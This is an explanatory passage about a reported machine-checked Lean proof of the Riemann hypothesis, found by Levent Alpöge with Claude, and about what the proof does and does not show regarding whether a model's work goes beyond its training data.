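Researchers can rarely rule out that a model has seen the answer to a small sum, but they can for a problem that nobody had solved. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

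The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran it through several independent checkers. Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

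No one had previously proved the hypothesis, so no training document could have contained this proof and Claude cannot have retrieved it. The statement that the hypothesis is true is much weaker evidence, because many mathematicians already believed it and a model could have repeated their view.

Retrieval could still have supplied parts of the argument. Rubinstein has also written a guide to the proof that lists the published results it uses. The Lean files build directly only on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and add no axioms, so they must include a proof of any published theorem they use that Mathlib lacks. Claude may have translated arguments for those theorems into Lean from papers in its training data, but it or Alpöge had to find the new steps, which no paper contained.

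The proof is therefore strong evidence that models can help produce solutions that go beyond anything in their training data, but it doesn't show which documents made this possible. Claude could have learned the relevant methods from research papers, textbooks, Lean code or its own attempts during reinforcement learning. The finished proof also doesn't show which ideas were Claude's and which were Alpöge's. To trace the methods, researchers would have to search the training data for arguments similar to individual lemmas, or calculate influence scores for those lemmas. Both require access to a corpus that Anthropic keeps private.
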